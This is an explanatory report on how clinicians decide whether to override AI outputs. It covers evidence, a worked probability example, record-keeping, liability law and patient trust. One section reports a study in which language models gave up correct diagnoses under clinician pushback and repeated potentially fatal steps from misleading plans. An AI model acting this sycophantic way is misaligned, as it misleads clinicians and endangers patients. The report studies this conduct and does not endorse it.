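The system in the trial could help with this step by producing a table that showed whether the physician, the AI or both had proposed each diagnosis, with the evidence for and against it. But the AI left this table out in 10% of the clinician-first cases, so a clinician may have to make the comparison herself.

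### Comparing reliability and settling the matter

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu divide diagnostic work between clinicians and AI into four zones. The clinician's judgement leads in the human-dominant zone, and the AI's output leads in the AI-dominant zone. In hybrid review, both contribute. Disagreement resolution applies when their answers conflict and someone has to choose between them.

A clinician who disagrees with an AI output can ask whether she or the AI usually performs better on that task. If she does, she can override the AI unless it has flagged something she missed. If the AI does, she needs a specific reason to override it, such as information it wasn't given. Which one performs better can vary between tasks within a single program. With qXR, for example, a radiologist needs a stronger reason to dismiss a mark for fluid than one for the hilum.

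Being better at a task also seems to help people recognise when the AI is wrong. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes a non-medical experiment in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People classifying bird photographs scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to always copy it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI overall are also better at deciding when to trust it, although the experiment did not test that explanation.

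The AI's confidence and the clinician's both matter, as well as the AI's average accuracy. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk in which the Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar described a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy, but its help did not improve their performance on average because they gave its predictions too little weight. Collaboration worked best when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, while uncertain AI advice made performance worse. Rajpurkar proposed letting the AI read the cases it is confident about and leaving the rest to clinicians, who would see its advice only when they were unsure.

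Clinicians often lack the figures this comparison requires. A radiologist may not know how often she is right about small nodules, or whether the software's published accuracy holds at her hospital. A local audit would help. Without one, her comparison is partly a guess, so she should put more effort into finding new evidence.

The most useful evidence is a fact that would change the decision and that the clinician, the AI or both have not taken into account. For the radiologist, it is the old scan. A second opinion from similar software is less useful because it may make the same mistake for the same reason.

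If the patient cannot wait, the clinician acts on her best estimate. If there is time and the decision is close, she asks a colleague, preferably describing the case before revealing her own opinion or the AI's, since colleagues also anchor on what they hear first. She also records her reason in case anyone later questions the decision.

### A worked example

Some disagreements with an AI are about probabilities, and arithmetic can show whether an override makes sense. Suppose a 46-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department short of breath. The doctor must decide whether to order a CT scan for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The figures below are invented.

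Suppose an unnecessary scan does 1 unit of harm through radiation, contrast dye and delay, and a scan that finds a clot brings 19 units of benefit. If the probability of a clot is p, the expected benefit of scanning is 19 × p and the expected harm is 1 × (1 − p). The two are equal when p = harm/(harm + benefit) = 1/(1 + 19) = 5%. The doctor should scan when p is above this action threshold.

The hospital has an AI tool that labels patients positive or negative for a clot. It flags 90% of patients who have a clot (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who do not (its specificity).

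Before looking at the output, the doctor puts the probability of a clot at 10%. Among 1,000 patients like this one, 100 would have a clot and the tool would flag 90 of them. It would also flag 90 of the 900 without a clot. After a positive output, the probability is therefore 90 out of 180, or 50%. If the tool's specificity at this hospital is only 70%, it flags 270 of the 900 patients without a clot, and the probability is 90 out of 360, or 25%.

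The same calculation applies to a negative output. The tool misses 10 of the 100 clots and correctly clears 810 patients, so the probability of a clot after a negative output falls to 10 out of 820, or 1.2%. The doctor can safely follow the output and skip the scan.

Now suppose the woman mentions that another hospital treated her for a clot two years ago. Her records do not show this, so the tool did not take it into account. The doctor raises her estimate of the probability of a clot to 40%. Among 1,000 such patients, 400 would have a clot and the tool would miss 40 of them. It would clear 540 of the other 600. After a negative output, the probability of a clot is 40 out of 580, or 6.9%. That is still above 5%, so the doctor is justified in overriding the tool and ordering the scan.

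| Doctor's own estimate | AI output | Specificity | Probability after the output | Decision at a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Positive | 90% | 50% | Scan |
| 10% | Positive | 70% | 25% | Scan |
| 10% | Negative | 90% | 1.2% | Do not scan |
| 40% | Negative | 90% | 6.9% | Scan, overriding the AI |

By the same calculation, with 90% specificity, she should override a negative output only if her own estimate is above about 32%, and a positive output only if it is below about 0.6%. When a missed disease is much worse than an unnecessary scan, it is very hard to justify overriding positive outputs, even if many of them are false alarms. If the next step were a risky operation instead of a scan, the threshold would be higher and overriding a positive output would be easier to justify.

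The doctor's 40% is only an estimate. If she had estimated 30%, the probability after a negative output would have been 4.5%, too low to justify a scan. She may not be able to tell a 30% risk from a 40% one, so it is worth phoning the other hospital to confirm the earlier clot.

The calculation also assumes that the AI's output gives her new information. Suppose her 10% estimate already accounts for a fast pulse and a recent long flight, and the tool calls the patient positive for the same reasons. Moving from 10% to 50% would count those facts twice. If the tool used only facts she had already weighed correctly, its output should not change her estimate.

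Overlap between the clinician's information and the tool's also matters for overrides. If her 40% comes from the earlier clot, which wasn't in the tool's data, the calculation is roughly sound. If it comes from facts that the tool also had, the negative output suggests that either she or the tool has weighted those facts badly. She can't tell which from the formula, so she again has to compare her reliability with the tool's.

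Clinicians don't seem to correct for this overlap unprompted. In a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, which *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) summarises, radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, which makes people adjust their judgement too little in response to an output. They also ignored the overlap between the AI's information and their own, which can make people adjust too much. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models mathematically how the AI's capability and the amount of overlap determine whether combining the two sources helps, does harm or is worse than leaving the task to the AI.

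### Arguing with a language model

A clinician who disagrees with an LLM's output can argue with it. If the model then changes its answer, it can feel as though a colleague has reconsidered and now agrees. But the change is weak evidence that the clinician is right, because many models shift their answers towards whatever the clinician says.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model analysed a case first alone, then again with a clinician's diagnoses and proposed next steps, along with an instruction to still do its own analysis. Adding an expert's reasoning raised the share of responses that included at least three of the expert's diagnoses from 65.8% to 93.5%.

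The researchers also gave the models misleading reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis. On average, the models included the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often than when they worked alone. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed. The misleading plans contained harmful next steps, and GPT-4o repeated 78% of those that expert clinicians had rated as potentially fatal.

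In another part of the study, a simulated clinician disputed the model's diagnosis. When GPT-4o was wrong and the clinician argued for the right answer, it switched every time. When it was right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong answer, it switched 97% of the time, so its agreement is almost no evidence of who was right. The versions of GPT-5 that reason at length before answering switched far less often, about 27% of the time when the clinician's argument was correct and about 6% when it was wrong. If one of these models switches to the clinician's answer, that is some evidence that she is right, but if it doesn't, that is only weak evidence that she is wrong.

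A clinician would struggle to predict how a particular model will respond when she disputes its correct diagnosis. GPT-5 without extended reasoning gave up the correct diagnosis 46% of the time when the clinician gave reasons for a wrong answer, but only 17% of the time when she asserted it without reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, giving way 43% of the time when she gave reasons and 74% when she didn't. Newer models have since replaced these and may behave differently, so the variation matters more than the exact percentages.

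Some models change their answers more readily to match the clinician's. Lopez and colleagues advise clinicians who use these models to get the AI's diagnoses before entering their own reasoning. For models that tend to keep their original answers, they recommend treating the output as a separate second opinion rather than discussing the case with the model. When the clinician added that she was not confident in her reasoning, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash recovered the accuracy they had lost to misleading input, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also improved.

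If the clinician's diagnosis still differs from the model's, the clinician can ask the model which facts support each one, then check those facts in the patient's record or a guideline. Pressing the model to reconsider mainly shows how easily it changes its answer.

### Could overriding make care worse?

All of this assumes that a clinician's override can improve on the AI. Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and three co-authors challenge that assumption in their essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (JAMA, August 2026). They argue that LLMs already match or outperform physicians at five tasks, including taking histories, diagnosing and choosing tests. They say that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, having a physician correct it will probably worsen its performance.

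A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covers 106 experiments comparing humans, AI, and the two combined. It reports differences in standard deviations so that experiments with different scoring can be compared. When humans alone did better than the AI alone, the combination outperformed the humans by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI alone did better, the combination did worse than the AI by an average of 0.54. In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, which closely resembles a clinician's situation when deciding whether to override an AI output.

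Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern in newer experiments with generative AI. Human-AI combinations scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the two working alone, or 0.20 below without the outlying experiments. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, which supports dividing the work more than it supports having a person check everything. AI agents found and read the studies for the analysis, and the human checks on their work were small.

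*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), an essay in Medical Economics, also cites two direct comparisons. In one, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of them. In the other, a trial with real patients, people with type 2 diabetes reached their best insulin dose in a median of 15 days with a voice-based AI, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Two co-authors have commercial interests in AI health care. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI healthcare company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

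The objection is serious, because the physicians in the CORA study would have scored higher by copying the AI than they did by using their own judgement. The oncologist Vinay Prasad, who sees little value in the essay's predictions, still agrees that doctors may worsen outcomes by overriding AI.

But the meta-analysis measured the average effect of the ways people usually override AI, so it does not show that an override based on a fact the AI lacked does harm. Diagnostic trials do not clearly support the essay either. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference between AI alone and physicians using it, and Cusacovich and colleagues found none among family doctors, but both trials were too small to rule out a meaningful difference in either direction. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), the essay makes an exception for radiology, where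 AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians.

Critics also question the accuracy figures, because researchers choose which cases to include. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* criticises a study of online urgent care that mainly covered simple respiratory and urinary complaints and excluded incomplete records. Even so, the AI made no recommendation in 21% of cases because its confidence was too low. A clinician cannot assume that its accuracy on the rest would hold for a patient with several illnesses and an incomplete record.

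Incomplete information is an even larger problem. In a comment on Prasad's post, a reader points out that somebody had usually assembled and checked the cases in these studies before giving them to the AI, which left physicians little to correct. In a clinic, a physician may be the only one who notices that a diagnosis in the record is ten years out of date, or that the patient has had a clot before. This argument supports overriding the AI when the physician has better information, but it would be weaker if AI systems became good at gathering and checking facts themselves.

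An unusual patient is a weaker reason to override the AI. The essay acknowledges studies in which physicians matched or beat AI on cases with atypical features. But physicians also do badly on unusual cases, as the internists' 15.9% suggests. Rarity alone does not favour the clinician, who still has to explain why this patient would mislead the AI.

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji objects that AI's better performance on individual tasks may not make patients healthier. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics in which an LLM tool improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure. This result is a good reason to require evidence about patients' health before replacing clinicians with AI. But the trial tested AI as an aid to clinicians, so it cannot show how AI would perform alone.

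A more accurate probability does not determine what to do, because the decision also depends on the patient's values. Suppose the breathless woman has had a bad reaction to contrast dye and dreads another scan. If the harm of an unnecessary scan is 3 units for her instead of 1, the threshold rises from 5% to 3/(3 + 19), or about 14%. Her 6.9% risk is now below the threshold, so the doctor should follow the negative output instead of overriding it. Someone has to ask the woman how she feels about the scan, but it could be a nurse or even a chatbot.

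In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, defends a role for doctors by asking whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in the emergency room. Many people would not, but that preference doesn't help a doctor decide when to overrule the software. She should follow the AI if it has proved more accurate on patients like hers and her only reason to disagree is a different hunch about facts it also had.

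## Recording an override and answering for it

A doctor who overrides an AI output may have to explain her decision months later to a colleague, a hospital review or a court. By then the vendor may have updated the software, so nobody can reproduce the output she saw. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently with the images. At those institutions, a lawyer could find the software's mark years later, even if the radiologist never recorded why she dismissed it.

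### What to write down

A useful note includes the AI output and the tool's version, the clinician's own finding, her reason for following or overriding the output, and the follow-up that would reveal a mistake. It should also state whether she formed her view before or after seeing the output. This list is a suggestion, not a professional standard.

The entry below is invented. It records an undercall of a sepsis risk score for a 68-year-old woman one day after a hip replacement.

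> **14:25** The sepsis tool (version 3.2) alerted at 14:10, showing a risk of 18% against an alert threshold of 10%. The triggers shown were a pulse of 112 and raised white cells. I saw the alert before I examined her. I think sepsis is unlikely. Her temperature is 37.1°C, her blood pressure is 128/76, her lactate is normal, her wound is clean and she is not confused. Her pulse fell to 86 after pain relief. I am departing from the alert because pain explains the pulse, and the dexamethasone she had in theatre can raise white cells. The tool does not read the anaesthetic chart. I am not giving antibiotics now. She will have hourly observations and repeat bloods at 18:00. Call me at once if her temperature reaches 38°C, her systolic pressure falls below 100 or she becomes confused.

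Another doctor can check this reason by looking for the steroid on the anaesthetic chart, whereas "clinical judgement" would give her nothing to check. The evening team can also see from the plan what would prove the first doctor wrong. Reasons picked from a menu rarely include that information. In the blood-pressure study from the first section, most overrides came with a reason such as repeating the measurement, which records an intention but not whether anyone carried it out.

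Clinicians don't have time to write this much about every output. A radiologist who dismisses an AI's mark on an ordinary blood vessel needs to write a few words at most. The fuller note is for decisions where a mistake could seriously harm the patient, including those where the clinician follows a surprising output.

### Safety reports and departmental review

Most overrides are ordinary disagreements and don't need a safety report. A clinician should file one if the same fault could affect another patient, if following the output would have caused serious harm, if the override itself contributed to harm, or if she could not override the tool in time. The sample entry probably qualifies, even though the patient came to no harm, because if the tool has no record of steroids given in theatre, it may overestimate the risk for many surgical patients.

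A report can also change who is responsible for the next error. *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward* describes a Shenzhen hospital's rules, which make developers liable if they fail to correct a known error "after proper notification". Without a report, a developer could claim it didn't know about the error.

A department that reviews only its overrides will miss the mistakes its clinicians make when they follow the AI. Suppose clinicians receive 600 sepsis alerts in three months, follow 540 and override 60. Reviewers check all 60 overrides and find 15 mistakes, or 25%, so the department considers telling staff to override less. Then the reviewers check a random 60 of the alerts that clinicians followed and find six mistakes. That rate is only 10%, but across 540 alerts it implies about 54 mistakes, more than three times as many as in the overrides. With a sample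 this small, the true number could be from about 25 to 110. The reviewers also need to check some patients who triggered no alert, or they won't find the infections that both the tool and the staff missed.

Knowing the outcome can make reviewers unfair. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes hindsight bias as a major influence on whether people think a radiologist should have spotted an abnormality. Reviewers can reduce this bias by judging each decision on what the clinician knew at the time before they see the outcome. The outcome is a poor guide to the quality of the decision, because reasonable overrides sometimes end badly and careless ones often do no harm. The department should not set a target for the override rate, because staff can meet it by changing what they click without making better decisions. If many clinicians override the same kind of alert for good reasons, the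 alert needs changing.

### The law in the EU and the US

The EU AI Act puts separate duties on the companies that build high-risk AI and the organisations that use it. Article 14, which contains the override requirement quoted in the first section, covers design. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires users such as hospitals to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. A hospital that forbade its nurses to depart from an alert would struggle to show that it had given them authority.

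These duties do not yet apply to most clinical tools. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by safety legislation, including medical devices. Software that reads scans or predicts sepsis usually counts as a medical device, so hospitals will mostly work to the later date. *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) reports that the European Parliament had wanted to exempt such products from the Act entirely because they already face heavy regulation.

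The Act's AI-literacy duty still applies to all AI systems, but in a weaker form. Organisations must take measures to make their staff AI-literate, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that the law no longer requires a specific level of literacy. Caroli calls the new duty closer to an obligation of means than of result, so a hospital has to make an effort but does not have to guarantee the result.

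Malpractice law, not the AI Act, determines whether a doctor was negligent. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) compares that law in the US and Germany. In both countries, the patient generally has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. The standard in both is what a competent physician would have done in the circumstances. In the US, a lay jury usually decides after hearing experts hired by each side, whereas German courts rely heavily on an independent expert they appoint.

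Neither following an AI nor overriding it automatically protects a doctor from liability. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts still hold the professional responsible when AI only assists. It adds that doctors may face liability for ignoring AI if it becomes part of standard care.

US malpractice law varies by state, as do many nursing and employment rules. A nurse who wants to know whether she can refuse to act on an alert and keep her job has to check her state's current law. The malpractice standard doesn't settle this, because it applies to her care after a patient is injured and doesn't prevent her employer from firing her.

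### What mock jurors think of disagreeing with AI

Few malpractice cases over medical AI have reached a verdict, so researchers ask laypeople to judge invented ones. Michael Bernstein and colleagues published the best-known experiment in NEJM AI in 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 people read about two lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the cases. One version did not mention AI, and the other four varied what the AI had found and whether participants learned its error rate.

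In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% of people sided with the patient when there was no AI, half did when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it. The radiologist made the same mistake every time, so the AI's output alone changed how people judged her.

Information about the AI's errors helped the radiologist. Some participants learned the AI's false omission rate, the share of its all-clear results that are wrong. Among those who read that both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, knowing the rate reduced the share who sided with the patient from a half to a third. Bernstein suspects that many people assume AI gets everything right. A hospital that audits its own tools would have such figures ready for court.

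*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports the team's follow-up with 282 participants, which varied how the radiologist worked. In both versions, the AI correctly flagged the scan and the radiologist still reported no bleed. When she had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's output, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. When she had read it once without the AI and again with it, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did. In the second version she read the scan twice and also formed a view before seeing the AI's output, so the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered to participants. Either way, she can benefit in court only if the record shows what she did, so the note should give the order of events.

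Tacconelli and colleagues studied a treatment decision instead of a missed finding. They repeated an experiment from Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer's *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021) and added German participants. In the scenario, a doctor treats a woman with ovarian cancer after consulting the hospital's AI, which recommends either the standard chemotherapy dose or a non-standard one. The doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms the patient. Participants rated how reasonable the decision was, from 1 to 7. The table groups their average ratings by the dose the patient received.

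| Who judged | Dose given | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US laypeople | Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| | Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 248 German physicians | Standard | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| | Non-standard | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| 1,358 German laypeople | Standard | 5.24 | 4.94 |
| | Non-standard | 4.80 | 4.73 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

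The American participants rated the doctor about 0.4 points more reasonable when she followed the AI, whichever dose she gave, so overriding it lowered her rating even when she gave the standard dose. The German physicians mainly gave lower ratings to the doctor who departed from both the AI's advice and standard care. All the averages were above the midpoint of 4, so participants tended to see even that decision as one a careful doctor could have made.

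These experiments leave out much of a real trial. Participants read a short summary and did not have to argue with other jurors. Tacconelli and colleagues also point out that their study used only one cancer case, and that physicians at teaching hospitals may judge differently from experienced court experts.

### Defensive agreement

People have some reason to judge the radiologist more harshly when the AI found the bleed. She had a warning that an unaided radiologist would not have had, and could have looked again. But a jury only hears about the warnings that turned out to be right, because nobody sues when a radiologist correctly dismisses a false alarm.

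This gives her a reason to agree with the AI even when she thinks it is wrong. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, co-author Grayson Baird says, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He says patients then face anxiety and unnecessary tests, and healthcare costs rise for everyone. In the LungIMPACT trial, a radiologist who protected herself by ordering a CT scan for every qXR hilum mark she disagreed with would have followed up about 16 marks that experts rejected for each one they upheld.

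### Does sharing responsibility improve decisions?

If sole liability makes clinicians defensive, shared liability might help them judge AI better. Liu and Wu tested this in a 2026 online experiment with 96 licensed physicians in China, reported in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. For each of ten written cases, the physicians made a diagnosis, saw advice from GPT-5.2, and could revise their diagnosis if it differed from the advice.

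The physicians were in four groups of 24. A control group read no specific message about responsibility. Another group read that physicians were fully responsible, and a third that physicians shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers. The fourth, "dynamic" group saw reminders of accountability when physician and AI disagreed. Calibration error measures the gap between a physician's confidence and actual accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1.

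| Group | Final accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Telling physicians that they carried all the responsibility made no detectable difference. Sharing responsibility equally made their confidence much less accurate. Their diagnostic accuracy also fell, but that drop could be due to chance. The equal and dynamic groups both agreed with the AI and changed their answers more often than the others, so the dynamic group's advantage seems to come from which advice its members accepted.

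Liu and Wu suggest that physicians who share responsibility may leave some of the thinking to the AI, but they did not measure how responsible anyone felt. The reminders may also have worked simply by prompting a second look, in which case "check this again" might work as well without mentioning responsibility. Nobody in the experiment faced a lawsuit, so the results are more useful for designing prompts than for deciding who should pay damages. The groups were small, and the team registered the study as a clinical trial only afterwards, though it had filed its plan elsewhere before collecting data.

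### Blame without power

Nurses can be in a worse position than the radiologist, who at least writes her own report. Suppose a sepsis alert fires for a man on dialysis, and the hospital's protocol calls for a large dose of intravenous fluid. His kidneys cannot remove the fluid, which could fill his lungs. The nurse knows this, but she needs a doctor's agreement to depart from the protocol, and the doctor is busy. She may harm him if she gives the fluid, but if she waits and he does have sepsis, the record will show that she ignored a warning.

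For *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), Darla, Miltz and colleagues surveyed 57 acute-care staff at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and interviewed 11, six of them nurses, about what they wanted from AI decision-support tools. Interviewees repeatedly said they wanted to make the final decision and have the authority to override the tool. Ten of the 11 preferred a mock alert that let them opt in to its recommendation over one that made them opt out.

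In the survey, 75% said they would trust AI advice about a stable ward patient, but only 44% about a critically ill one. So staff want their own judgement to count most when they have the least time to question an alert. Darla and colleagues also gave some interviewees a sepsis scenario, but left out the nurses because the decisions might fall outside their scope of practice. This shows the difficulty for nurses, who may be the first to see that an alert is wrong without being allowed to decide what to do about it.

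The study used mock alerts and volunteers from one health system, and several of the researchers work on a trial of a similar AI alert. It measured what staff want, not how often hospitals overrule them.

### Who should answer for a mistake

The clinician is the obvious person to hold responsible. She can examine the patient and is usually the last person able to stop a bad recommendation. The patient also knows whom to ask for an explanation. If several parties share the blame, each may assume that another has checked. Many people accept this view, at least in dentistry. In a Romanian survey, *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, 77.4% of respondents held the clinician responsible for an incorrect AI-assisted diagnosis, compared with 49.5% for the developer and 28.3% for the institution. (They could choose more than one.)

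A clinician rarely chooses the tool or sets its alert threshold, and cannot repair it. If she alone is held responsible for its failures, the hospital and the developer have less reason to prevent them. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* separates legal liability from the clinician's duty to review outputs, the hospital's duty to monitor its tools and the vendor's duty to keep them accurate. It finds all four poorly defined in the studies it reviews. In one study, nobody had decided who was responsible for 12 missed diagnoses of pulmonary embolism.

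Rules for sharing liability can also make it safer for a clinician to agree with the AI than to disagree, whatever her own judgment of the case, as they do at the Shenzhen hospital. The hospital holds developers liable for proven design flaws and takes responsibility itself for training and audit logs. However, a clinician who overrides a correct recommendation "bears liability for any resulting harm", apparently even if her reasons were good. If she follows a wrong recommendation after completing the required checks, the hospital opens a shared review.

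A fairer rule would judge the clinician on what she knew and could do. The nurse with the dialysis patient should answer for whether she examined him, raised the alarm and recorded both. The hospital should answer for a protocol that required the fluid and gave her no quick way to refuse it. The developer should answer if it knew the tool misjudged dialysis patients and did not fix it or warn anyone.

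## How patients come to trust or distrust AI in their care

The man with the lung nodule will probably never see the radiologist's reasons for dismissing the software's mark. He has to decide whom to believe based on a chatbot's answer, his family doctor's opinion and a report that mentions an AI warning.

A patient whose radiologist overrode AI software could trust or distrust the software, the radiologist, or the hospital that bought it. He might think the software is very accurate but suspect the hospital of using it to employ fewer radiologists. Or he might know nothing about the software and accept it because he trusts his doctor.

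Researchers have mostly studied trust in the tool. *Trust, Risk, and Uncertainty Surrounding the Use of AI in Health Care* (Godinho Nascimento, Abdulkarim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 papers on public perception from 2022 to 2024. Twenty-eight dealt with trust in an algorithm, four with trust in the people around it and three with trust in organisations. Patients often care more about the people than about the tool. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, 86.2% of patients trusted healthcare institutions, while 49% had little or no familiarity with AI. In interviews, patients said they trusted the physician rather than the system.

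### Accuracy, human contact and privacy

Accuracy was the most common concern, appearing in ten of the 41 papers. Six described a loss of human contact, and four described worries about privacy, data handling or bias. These are counts of papers, so they don't show how many patients have each worry.

People who worried about losing human contact said that AI lacks empathy and intuition and cannot give them personal attention. Some preferred a human doctor even when AI would have shortened their wait. In a Polish survey, *Expectations and concerns of primary healthcare patients in rural areas*, losing direct contact with the doctor was the most common worry, ahead of errors. Only 5.9% of those patients said they would fully trust an AI diagnosis made with a doctor's involvement, and 40.7% were unsure.

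Privacy can be a reason to trust AI as well as to distrust it. Godinho Nascimento and colleagues describe people who would rather give sensitive information to an AI than to a doctor because they thought the AI was less likely to misuse it.

Early research presented patients as resistant to medical AI in general. *Patients' Perceptions Toward Human–Artificial Intelligence Interaction in Health Care* summarises influential 2019 work by Longoni and colleagues, in which 26% of people signed up for a diagnosis by AI and 40% for one by a human. Most preferred the human even if that meant a higher risk of misdiagnosis. Few people had then used anything like today's AI systems, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. But participants were more willing to choose AI if a human made the final treatment decision, and recent surveys still find this preference.

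### An experiment that separates the reasons

In a conjoint experiment, patients choose between options that differ in several ways at once, which helps show what they would give up to get something else. Asking them directly what matters to them doesn't show this, because they can say that accuracy, privacy and a kind doctor are all very important.

In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,000 US adults in December 2024. Participants imagined having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. A booth at a clinic would photograph it, and an AI would give an initial diagnosis. Each participant compared six pairs of imagined visits, for a total of 36,000 visits across the survey. They chose one visit from each pair and rated how much they would trust each diagnosis.

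The visits varied in six features: the AI's accuracy, whether a clinician was present, what participants learned about the AI's training data, and whether the AI had each of three approvals. The researchers set each feature at random, so visits with and without a clinician were the same, on average, in the other five features. If participants chose visits with a clinician more often, the clinician must have been the reason.

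The table gives each feature's average effect on the probability that someone chose a visit. For example, the clinician's effect of 18.4 percentage points means that people chose about 59% of visits with a clinician and 41% of those without.

| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Effect in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner (GP) | 32.5 (31.0 to 33.9) |
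| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a GP | 24.8 (23.4 to 26.2) |
| AI about as good as a GP | AI worse than a GP | 19.1 (17.7 to 20.5) |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 (17.3 to 19.5) |
| Training data representative of the US population | No information | 11.9 (10.6 to 13.1) |
| Approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Not approved | 11.1 (10.1 to 12.1) |
| Certified by the Mayo Clinic | Not certified | 11.1 (10.1 to 12.1) |
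| Certified by the local hospital | Not certified | 7.8 (6.8 to 8.8) |
| Training data disproportionately white, male and wealthy | No information | No detectable difference |

The features affected trust ratings in much the same way. Bracic and colleagues conclude that accuracy mattered most, but that finding depends partly on the range of accuracy levels they offered. Much of accuracy's effect comes from avoiding an AI worse than a GP. Improving the AI from GP level to specialist level added only 5.7 points (24.8 minus 19.1), less than a third of the effect of having a clinician there.

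It is also unclear why participants wanted a clinician present. The researchers used the clinician's presence to represent human oversight, but they told participants only that a clinician would be there during the visit. Some participants may have expected the clinician to check the AI's diagnosis, and others may have wanted someone to talk to.

Approval by the local hospital reassured people less than approval by the FDA or the Mayo Clinic, perhaps because people recognise those two names more readily. But local approval is the most likely of the three to show whether a tool works on that hospital's patients, since a tool with FDA clearance can still do badly there.

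Participants reacted the same way when told that the training data were unrepresentative as when told nothing about the data. They may have reasonably assumed that undisclosed data would be just as skewed. They may also not have realised that an AI trained mostly on white patients could misread a rash on darker skin.

Every visit in the experiment involved AI, so the results cannot show how many people would have refused it. Participants also read about features that real patients rarely hear about, and a rash is less frightening than a possible cancer.

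When the stakes are higher, clinical approval alone does not satisfy every patient. *Exploring patient and clinician opinions, perspectives and acceptance* reports a survey about using AI to diagnose prostate cancer from tissue samples. Of 130 patients, 57 would be comfortable with a clinically approved tool without knowing more about it, while 66 wanted more information. The factor patients most often called important was who had ultimate responsibility for the diagnosis (105 of 128).

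### Relationships and past treatment

The clinician in the rash experiment was a stranger, but many real patients already know their doctor. *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* describes interviews with men at a hospital that used AI to help diagnose prostate cancer. One explained his confidence by saying he had been satisfied with a hernia operation, a knee replacement and a shoulder treatment at other hospitals. His trust in medical staff seemed to extend to the technology they used.

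Other interviews support this. *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care* summarises a study of ten Danish patients who trusted their GPs and were willing to share their data with AI that supported the GP but did not replace them. In *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, a patient said that knowing what information the AI used and being on the same wavelength as the clinician would help them trust a decision to skip a further heart scan. These studies are small, and the prostate patients had mostly had good care, so they provide little evidence about patients who have had bad experiences.

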